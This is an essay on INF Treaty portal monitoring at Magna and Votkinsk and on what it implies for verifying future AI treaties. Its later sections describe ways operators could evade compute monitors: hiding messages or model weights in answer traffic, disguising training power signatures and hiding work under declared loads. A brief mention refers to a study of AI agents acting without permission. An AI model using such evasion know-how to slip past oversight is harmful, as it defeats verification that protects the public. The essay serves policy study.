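The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that nobody spied. Spies can go unnoticed for years. The American John Walker sold Navy secrets to the Soviet Union for about 17 years before the FBI arrested him in 1985. If the Americans had caught an inspector spying, they could have had him removed without a trial or publicity. A company that lost a trade secret might also have kept quiet to avoid alarming its customers. Alliant, which owned the plant by 2001, declined to comment when the Deseret News wrote about the end of the monitoring.

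A major theft by the inspectors themselves seems unlikely. They never entered the plant and travelled under American supervision, and the treaty's determined opponents in the Senate would have been eager to publicise a scandal. The inspectors much more likely reported useful details they could observe legally, such as the size of the motors and how often they were shipped out. Soviet intelligence valued this kind of information. A CIA booklet cited by the Los Angeles Times estimated that about 90 percent of the Western technical material the Soviets collected in the late 1970s and early 1980s was unclassified.

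The best evidence would be in the files of the FBI and of OSIA's counterintelligence staff. The OSIA papers in Salt Lake City are unlikely to settle the question. The Utah State Historical Society's *The United States On-Site Inspection Agency Records, 1988-1992* (2000) lists three boxes containing two histories and ten folders of letters about the inspectors' civic and social activities.

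## How the monitoring ended and what it proved

In early May 2001, the Deseret News published the schedule for the Russians' departure from Utah. Visiting dignitaries would replace many of the inspectors for the last days. The Russian flag would come down at Magna on 28 May, a ceremony and banquet would follow in West Jordan the next day, and most of the team would fly home on 30 May. The inspectors still had one monthly report to sign. They had also asked for help finding charities to take what they were leaving behind, and the Boy Scouts had requested some of it.

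The inspectors left because the treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years after it took effect, not because of a dispute. INF monitoring stopped at both plants on 31 May 2001, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had taken over OSIA's work. Short-notice inspections under the treaty also ended that year. The ban on the missiles had no end date, so each government now had to check the other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence.

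### How the Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009

The Americans stayed at Votkinsk after 2001 because another treaty gave them a separate right to be there. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited their long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in December 1994. The next month, American monitors began START work at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where workers had assembled the SS-24, a rail-based missile with ten warheads. The United States and Ukraine agreed to close the Pavlograd post after five months.

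Under START, the monitors had to count missiles. A single SS-20 would have violated the INF Treaty, but START allowed the SS-25 and limited each side to 1,100 warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles. Monitors at the factory gate could count missiles exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that American satellites had produced only uncertain estimates of how many missiles the Soviet factories made.

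The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to START, shows how much the negotiators borrowed from the INF rules. The host still gave 30 minutes' notice of a large cargo and had to satisfy the monitors about what it was. The monitors viewed and measured a missile's canister and read its serial number, which inspectors could look for later at a missile base. But they had no right to open or X-ray a canister that the host had declared to hold a missile. The host could choose imaging only to prove that a container did not hold a missile.

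The Americans stayed at Votkinsk after their INF rights ended in 2001, but they could no longer X-ray or open canisters. They could count and measure the canisters but not check what was inside.

START also gave Russia the right to monitor a second plant in Utah, Thiokol's factory at Promontory, which did the final assembly of the Peacekeeper intercontinental missile. The United States never deployed a mobile intercontinental missile. It classed the Peacekeeper as mobile anyway, partly to persuade the Soviets to accept monitors at their own plants, according to the Congressional Research Service. As under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States opened a plant mainly for reciprocity.

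The Russians left Magna because their INF rights expired. Russia apparently never set up a post at Promontory. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency writes that the post "was to be located" there and that Russia's right to establish it ended on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making Peacekeepers. Some other accounts confuse the two Utah plants. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) attributes the departure from the Hercules plant to the end of American missile production, and *Russian Inspection Station* states that the inspectors used their Magna buildings for START. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency is the better authority because it escorted the Russians.

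START expired on 5 December 2009. The Americans left Votkinsk the day before, after more than 21 years. Moscow did not want them back, and a source close to the talks told RIA Novosti that one reason was that Russian monitoring in the United States had ended in 2001.

In Washington each party blamed the other's president. Congressional officials told The Washington Times (2009) that the Obama administration said it had "got stuck" with a deal the Bush administration had made. Paula DeSutter, who had run treaty verification at the State Department under Bush, replied that she had sent Moscow only a proposal that left out Votkinsk, and that Obama's negotiators could have put it back. In *Revisiting Votkinsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Jeffrey Lewis was astonished by the suggestion that this would have been easy. His doubt seems justified, since Russia had already been offered a treaty without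 monitoring at Votkinsk and no longer had monitors of its own at an American plant to lose.

### New START, and no inspections at all

The replacement treaty, New START, took effect in February 2011 without any portal monitoring.

| | INF Treaty | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| American monitors | Votkinsk, to 2001 | Votkinsk; Pavlograd for five months | None |
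| Soviet or Russian monitors | Magna, to 2001 | Right to a post at Promontory, apparently unused | None |
| Check on a missile leaving Votkinsk | Measurement, X-ray, eight openings a year | Measurement of the canister, serial number | 48 hours' notice from Russia |

In *New START*, Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, defended a simpler system of up to 18 inspections a year at bases and other sites, compared with 28 under START. Russia had only 35 sites left to inspect, half the Soviet number. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia was also adding six or seven mobile missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had built dozens.

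Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, disagreed. He had analysed the treaty for the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and thought it was foolish to give up the gate at Votkinsk to save a few million dollars a year. New START did not limit missiles in storage, and without monitors the United States could not count how many Russia was making. Smith is right about the lost count, but how much it mattered depends on whether Russia was stockpiling missiles. The low production rate suggests that it was not stockpiling many, at least in the treaty's first years.

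Even the simpler inspections under New START have not taken place since March 2020, according to Schneider (2026). In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had breached the treaty by refusing inspections, and three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to respect the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

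New START, the last nuclear arms pact between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). At their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December 2026, no nuclear arms treaty gives the United States or Russia the right to inspect the other's missile plants or bases.

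### The figures that exist

Neither government appears to have published totals for the vehicles its inspectors checked, the missile stages they measured or the questions they raised. The numbers should be in the monthly reports, about 155 from each plant.

The Federation of American Scientists text gives an average of 400 to 500 vehicles "entering and leaving" the Magna plant each week. If that traffic held up for the 673 weeks of monitoring, roughly 270,000 to 340,000 vehicles left the plant, or half as many if the average counts each vehicle both on the way in and on the way out. Most of these vehicles would have been too small to need more than a glance.

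The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 279 Soviet and Russian inspections and 290 American ones under "continuous monitoring" up to June 1994. It does not define what counts as one inspection. The figures may count arrivals of inspectors. They can hardly count vehicle checks, since Magna had more than 279 of those in two weeks.

In the first year, each side alleged about half a dozen minor violations under the treaty as a whole, according to the Los Angeles Times, and most concerned a stray training missile or launcher that satellites had spotted. One Soviet complaint was about an old Pershing launcher that belonged to the West German air force, which the treaty did not cover. Secretary of State Baker told Congress in 1989 that there had been no violations, but the US government later changed its position, as its 1993 compliance report showed.

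Smith, citing Defense Department testimony from 1991, gives the yearly cost of the American work at both sites as $12.4 million. Trembley's thesis gives the same figure, from OSIA, as the cost of the monitoring system alone, so one of them may have mislabelled it. An annual cost of about this size is plausible, given what the United States spent on Votkinsk in the first year, and would total roughly $160 million over 13 years. Moscow's spending at Magna is unknown, apart from the cost of the housing.

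### Working procedures and missing missiles

As the Russians prepared to leave, Amy Fielding, a spokeswoman for the American escorts, told the Deseret News that 13 years of cooperation had shown "this type of thing can work". This could mean that inspectors and hosts followed the rules, that no banned missile left either plant, or that both countries obeyed the treaty everywhere. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

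The evidence that the monitoring worked is strongest for its procedures. Two hostile governments kept officers at each other's factory gates for nearly 13 years, and the plants went on working. The monitoring continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, and OSIA reported in 1994 that the break-up had not affected it. According to the Federation of American Scientists text, the inspections developed into what the negotiators had envisioned, apart from the X-ray dispute. OSIA wrote that history and had an interest in a favorable verdict, and its detailed account stops in 1991. But the two governments copied much of the system into START, which they probably would not have done if it had failed.

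It is harder to establish whether a banned missile ever left Votkinsk, but very likely no complete SS-20 did. From the end of March 1990 until May 2001, the Americans could X-ray every missile that left the plant, which was producing a missile that looked like the SS-20. There is no public sign that they found an SS-20. For the first 20 months, however, they had to rely on a few opened canisters, and three missiles left the plant unscanned during the dispute. Stages could also have left separately in short railcars, though someone would have had to assemble them elsewhere.

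### Why a clean record at Magna shows so little

At Magna the conclusion is just as likely to be true, but mostly for reasons other than the inspections. Hercules had stopped making Pershing II motors a year before the inspectors arrived, and the United States then destroyed all 234 of its Pershing IIs in front of Soviet inspectors. To resume production in secret, the United States would have needed money, workers, a reason to do it, and somewhere to keep missiles it could not openly test or deploy.

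A little arithmetic shows how this weakens the evidence. Let p be the chance, before monitoring, that a plant will try to ship banned motors, and d the chance that inspectors would catch it. If they find nothing, the remaining chance that it cheated is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 90 percent. If the Soviets began with a 20 percent suspicion of Hercules, a clean record would have cut it to 2.4 percent and reassured them a great deal. If they began at 1 percent, their suspicion would have fallen to 0.1 percent, and they would have learned almost nothing new.

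The record is even weaker evidence of how good the inspectors were. If there was a 1 percent chance of a cheating attempt during the 13 years, inspectors who caught 90 percent of attempts had a 99.1 percent chance of finding nothing, compared with 100 percent for inspectors who never caught anyone.

A better test would have been for the Americans to occasionally hide a dummy motor in a truck, with Moscow's agreement but without warning the team at the gate. No such test appears in the published accounts of Magna. The Soviet post did show that a working, privately run plant could send hundreds of vehicles a week past foreign inspectors for a dozen years and still make rocket motors.

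### Cheating somewhere else

Some critics expected little from inspectors even at Votkinsk. As the Senate took up the treaty in January 1988, Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* that on-site inspection was oversold. He said Americans would trust a clean inspection most when they already believed the Soviets were complying. If satellites had given them grounds for suspicion and inspectors then found nothing, they might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence.

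Halsted aimed this argument mainly at short-notice inspections, and it is less persuasive against permanent portal monitoring. Portal monitors can inspect without first making an accusation, so finding nothing on a given day is not a failed search. His other argument, which applies to both, was that the real protection against cheating was the Soviets' lack of motive. They could openly build more SS-25s, which could reach every target the SS-20 could.

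A government that wanted banned missiles would have built them somewhere other than the one factory with foreign monitors at the gate. At Magna, it could have used the other rocket motor plants in the Bacchus Works, since the fence enclosed only Plant No. 1. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that even START's much broader checks on mobile missiles would not have prevented a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some.

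Defenders of portal monitoring accept that it would push cheating to other sites, and they regard this as its benefit. A government that can't cheat at its known plant has to equip another one, supply it with motors and canisters, and train people to work there in secret. This costs money and gives satellites and informants more to find. Smith describes a division of labour in which monitors count missiles at declared plants while intelligence agencies look for hidden ones. The argument is strong for Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had the tools and staff to assemble an SS-20 at short notice. It is weaker for Magna, because staff at the neighbouring plants already knew how to make rocket motors.

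The other argument for the inspections is that they taught officials to work together. An American defence executive told The Moscow Times in 2012 that a generation of officers and defence industry people on both sides had "grown up together". The newspaper credits the INF experience with helping to create the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, later ran Raytheon's part of that work. Gottemoeller reports that START inspections also began stiffly and grew easier, and that inspectors on both sides told each other it was "not personal".

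These working relationships were real and probably useful, though the end of the Cold War would have brought some of this cooperation anyway. They didn't keep the two governments cooperating for long. By 2007 Putin was saying that the INF Treaty no longer served Russia's interests, and in the same 2012 article Connell himself saw little reason for optimism.

### The missile no gate would have caught

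An early violation of the treaty involved the SS-23, a banned shorter-range missile that Votkinsk had once assembled. The Soviet Union had given some to its allies in Eastern Europe without telling the United States. DeSutter testified in the House Armed Services Committee's *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019) that the Soviet Union at first said these missiles had only conventional warheads, but that the Americans then found the allies also had the parts for attaching nuclear ones. The missiles had presumably left the factory before monitoring began in July 1988, too early for the monitors at its gate to detect them.

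Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, was a far more serious issue. American officials had known of a violation since about 2010 and raised it with Moscow in 2013. The State Department formally found Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, told the House Armed Services Committee that the United States had seen the missile fly beyond the permitted range and that Russia had fielded about 100 or more. Russia denied breaking the treaty and accused the United States of breaking it.

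The INF monitors had been gone for nine years by 2010, but keeping them at Votkinsk would not have helped the United States identify the 9M729 cruise missile as a violation. The treaty gave the Americans no right to monitor the gate of a cruise missile plant. Even with that right, they would have had trouble recognising a violation, because a missile that is legal on a ship can be illegal on a truck. The United States took its complaint to Moscow only after it had become clear that the 9M729 was ground-launched, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Measuring the missile as it left the factory could not have shown how it would be launched or how far it would fly.

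Gottemoeller has used the 9M729 cruise missile to defend New START's lack of portal monitoring. Smith replies that nobody put monitors at Votkinsk to find secret cruise missiles, and he compares the argument to blaming a medicine for not being a vaccine. He is right that the case doesn't discredit portal monitoring for its intended purpose. But it does limit what we can infer about a country's conduct elsewhere from finding no violations at one gate.

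American intelligence found the 9M729 without inspectors, but Russia kept the missile despite six years of complaints. Secrecy made it harder to put pressure on Moscow, because NATO allies did not fully accept the finding until Washington showed them more of its evidence. The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty in February 2019 and left on 2 August.

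## What inspectors at the edge of an AI data centre could see

The Soviets could monitor Hercules with a fence, a gate and a tape measure because the treaty banned a large object that had to leave by road. An AI data centre, a building full of computers that train and run AI models, has no close equivalent to a rocket motor. If a future treaty banned training runs (the long calculations that produce models) above a certain size, inspectors at the fence could try to track the chips that do the calculation, the model weights it produces, or the calculation itself. Chips come and go by truck. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. The weights can leave through a cable, and the calculation need never leave the building.

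Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists permanent portal monitoring among the methods nuclear inspectors have used. By his count, the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear treaty had no known major failure. Some earlier systems failed, most notably one that focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. He concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking an AI treaty could be reduced to ones nuclear inspectors have already managed. That reduction would take preparation, above all a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing what ran on them.

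### Counting chips

Chips are the closest match to a rocket motor because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. After the first count, inspectors at the gate could keep a running total by adding the chips that arrive and subtracting those that leave. Unless monitoring began before the building had any chips, the first count would require going inside, which Soviet inspectors never did at Magna.

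Chips are also much smaller than missile stages. At Magna the inspectors could ignore any cargo too small to be a Pershing II first stage, which weighed more than four tonnes. An AI chip fits in a briefcase, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search bags as well as trucks, or else check regularly that the chips were still in place. They could check a random sample. If 100 of 10,000 chips were missing and inspectors looked for 300 chosen at random, the formula for the canisters at Votkinsk gives a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing.

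Inspectors can work out how much computing a site could do from a correct count of its chips. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second in a common number format. At that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ operations in 37 days. Real training is slower, but a site of this size could clearly exceed such a limit within months. Inspectors could not tell from the chip count alone whether it had done so.

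### Weights on a cable

The time it takes to send a model's weights is

t = 8 × N × b / R

where N is the number of weights, b the bytes used to store each one, and R the speed of the link in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second it would leave in about 27 minutes. At 1 megabit a second it would take about 185 days, or 46 days if the company compressed each weight to half a byte.

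Inspectors who controlled the only cable could therefore delay the export of a model by limiting the link's speed, but customers' questions and the model's answers use the same cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. A token carries at most about 17 bits, so the answers alone could need 6.8 gigabits a second. A link that fast could also carry the 2-terabyte model out in 39 minutes, while a limit of 1 megabit a second would leave room for the answers from only about 30 chips. A speed limit could work for a small site or one without outside customers, but at a large commercial site someone would have to check what the traffic contained.

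Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would allow this without showing the inspectors the traffic. It would work as follows:

- The gateway sits on every data link between the computers and the outside world.
- It overwrites the parts of each message's header that could carry a hidden signal, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
- It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends the inspectors only the hash.
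- The company stores the data itself. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the company must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that the declared model gives the same answers.

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could open eight canisters a year. Inspectors at a data centre could make thousands of checks, because checking a record doesn't require unloading a railcar. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

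The main weakness is that a company could hide a message in the answers. Small rounding differences between chips can change the text when an answer is rerun, so the checkers must tolerate some variation, which the company could use to encode the message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. For their 200,000 chips, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out the 2-terabyte model in less than five days. This is a worst case in which the company controls every answer, and software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable could largely prevent such leaks.

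The gateway exists only as a design, though its inventors expect a demonstration version to require little more than a few months' work by a small team of engineers. It would also be useless if someone could walk out with the data. Passenger cars could leave Magna unchecked through the smaller exits, but someone leaving a data centre could carry out the whole model on a drive in a pocket.

### A training run that stays inside

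Even a perfect gateway could miss a banned training run. A company could train the model inside the data centre, keep the weights there and send out only the model's answers, which look like any other text. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving and does not directly prevent the work. Spot checks might expose answers from an undeclared model, but the company would need to send out very little if it used the model only for a few valuable questions, such as how to design a better one.

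One way to fill this gap is to make the company account for its chips' time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check this account by rerunning samples of the declared work. For a training run, the company would save copies of the weights at intervals. The inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, load the first into a separate cluster, repeat the training with the same data and code, and compare the result with the second. If the declared work proved genuine and took up nearly all the chips' time, too little would remain for a large hidden run.

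Rerunning samples requires no new kind of chip, but it requires a cluster that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A company might also fake records that pass the test, so researchers still have to develop checks for forged data and code. Even a genuine record does not prove that the chips did nothing else, because the company could run a job efficiently and claim that it took longer. Inspectors therefore need an independent measure of how heavily the chips were used.

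### What the electricity meter can add

Electricity also enters from outside, and a meter on the supply cable could stay under the inspectors' control. The energy it records is

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

where C₁ is the number of declared operations, C₂ the number of hidden ones, r₁ and r₂ the energy that each kind of operation uses, and E₀ the energy for cooling and everything else. The inspectors know E and have the company's figure for C₁. But the company can lower r₁, for example by changing the chips' clock speed or the values they multiply, and use the energy it saves for hidden work. The total then looks normal.

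In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how far this could go on A100 chips. The table applies their results to the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, assuming the same shares hold for a whole site.

| What the inspectors have | Hidden work, as a share of the chips' declared capacity | Time to reach 10²⁵ hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, worst case | Up to 116% | 32 days |
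| Power readings only, one evasion schedule | At least 41% | 90 days |
| Power readings, reruns of declared work and the tightest other restrictions | Up to 5.9% | 629 days |

The first figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work, so total energy alone is a poor check. It is much more useful when combined with reruns, although a patient company could still exceed the limit in less than two years.

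The pattern of power use may reveal more than the total. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide training, the program detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but the program still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. In small trials, the disguise also made training take roughly two to four times as much computing.

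These results look promising for a post at the fence, but the power readings came from a simulation. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the alarm. The main tests also assumed that nothing between the chips and the meter, such as a large battery, smoothed the signal.

Sensors closer to the chips do better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe on the power supply of a single chip first recorded its declared work, and a program then flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds. The method depends on an honest reference recording, as did the neutron readings that INF inspectors compared at missile bases. Adding 18 samples of training to the 340 five-second reference samples that set the alarm level made the program miss one kind of hidden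 training completely, without causing more false alarms. Inspectors would also have to enter the building to fit the probes.

### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Many chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but a small group can answer questions on its own. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At the speeds that Cankaya and colleagues assume, such a group would need about 4.4 megabits a second for its answers. Working alone, 128 A100s would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart think existing equipment would need only minor changes, but inspectors would have to see the cables inside.

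One objection is that training needs less and less communication. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which separate groups of chips train largely on their own and only occasionally exchange parts of the model. The method cut traffic between groups about a hundredfold and matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

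Those links were still hundreds of times faster than 4.4 megabits a second. At the slower speed, one copy of the 12-billion-weight model would take about 12 hours to send. Douillard and colleagues exchanged each part of the model every 24 training steps, or every 24 seconds if a step takes a second. A strict limit would therefore obstruct this method, but treaty negotiators would probably have to tighten it as methods improved. The technique is a bigger problem for inspectors who look only for large sites, because several small sites can train a model together. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this makes training harder to detect and shut down.

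### Counters inside the chips

The most direct method would be to have each chip record its own work, as Baker proposed in 2023. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. More generally, he finds that the tools a treaty would need most are among the least developed.

Baker had become more cautious about chips two years later, when he and his colleagues warned that without a major effort, security features built into AI chips would probably have "irreparable design flaws". They recommended combining six largely independent kinds of evidence: chip features, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They expect that a determined government could evade the first three until engineers make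 substantial progress.

### No tape measure for danger

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) doubt that arms control methods are ready for AI. They point out that INF inspectors took physical measurements, which experts could compare with an objective standard. Nobody has an equivalent way to show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

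This is a strong argument against a treaty that bans "dangerous" models, because no inspector could measure danger the way the Americans measured a 3.07-metre second stage. It is a weaker argument against limits on chips or operations, which inspectors can at least try to count. But as Baker and colleagues concede, proving that a training run stayed below a certain size does not prove that the resulting model is safe, and better methods may produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

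A lower limit would also make secret sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to be the first part of a treaty to fail. They cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which had identified the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked for large sites in public sources, so governments could find more. But satellites may miss data centres that use less than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H100 is faster than the A100, so a site that size could break the treaty by reaching 10²⁵ operations in less than the 37 days calculated earlier.

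Tracking every new chip from the factory would stop hidden sites from growing but would not reveal the chips they already had. To find those, inspectors would depend heavily on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, as the United States depended on intelligence to find the 9M729 missile. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a small hidden site needs few employees.

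## Placing foreign inspectors at a private AI company

Inspectors at the fence of a data centre could learn something about its chips, cables and power use, but not what the company's researchers were working on. Several recent proposals would therefore send foreign inspectors inside.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants no one to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are on site, and either country's inspectors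 can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous on-site checks. Sites sensitive for national security could have more automatic instruments and fewer foreign visitors. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. To check this ban, the two countries could place "embedded auditors" in selected organisations, such as former AI research companies.

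Scher and colleagues considered portal monitoring under the INF Treaty and concluded that similar monitoring of data centres would give only "some clues". They understate what the teams at Magna and Votkinsk could check when they write that INF inspectors could not go inside the trucks, but their conclusion about data centres is still sound.

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose broader access. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, staff messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They could also question employees and use AI to search the logs for violations. Choussat and Khoja say this would be easy to set up because most AI companies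 already record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

A more modest option is the chip-counting visit that Scher and Thiergart proposed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests modeling such visits on START. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

### What governments and companies have said

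All these plans come from researchers. When Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause advanced AI development if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as an example of the problem verification is meant to solve.

Neither government has an obvious body to run inspections. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an American executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating AI models, but it is voluntary and focuses on cyber risks. In China, many ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The two governments also disagree about the role of the United Nations, so *Challenges and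 Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suggests bilateral steps, including official talks on military uses of AI.

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to Choussat and Khoja. The website Demystify reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested an international body that includes China, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Neither the endorsements nor Lehane's suggestion commits a company to admitting Chinese inspectors.

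British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety on 30 November 2026 and hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offers companies independent evaluation of their models by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that will also publish proposed international standards. The document does not mention on-site inspectors or access for foreign governments. Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, the checks would presumably depend on companies' cooperation.

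### What METR saw and what it could publish

In a recent example of such cooperation, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on performance, computing and staffing. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

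METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

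METR had seen the evidence that Anthropic removed. Anthropic could show this evidence to outsiders because it controlled what they published. That control would offer little protection with a Chinese inspector, whose job would be to report to Beijing. The MIRI draft requires the inspecting body to give both governments everything it collects, unfiltered.

The redactions also affected how reassuring the public evidence looked. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said the true figure was plausibly above two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's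 Risk Report*, 2026).

Companies do not always redact so much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier METR study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act without permission. The redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* left out nothing important to the conclusions, apart from a few noted exceptions. The speed of a company's research, and the reasons for it, are probably more useful to competitors than the information in that study.

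Full access would not have removed the uncertainty either. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method of analysis. If a treaty had capped the pace at 1.5 times, inspectors with the same data could have argued that the company had complied or that it had not.

### Choosing two sites that match

Suppose the United States and China agree to the MIRI draft's limits on training and exchange resident inspectors at one site each. The American developer has an office in California and a data centre in Texas with 100,000 H100s. The Chinese developer has an office in Hangzhou and a data centre of similar size in Inner Mongolia.

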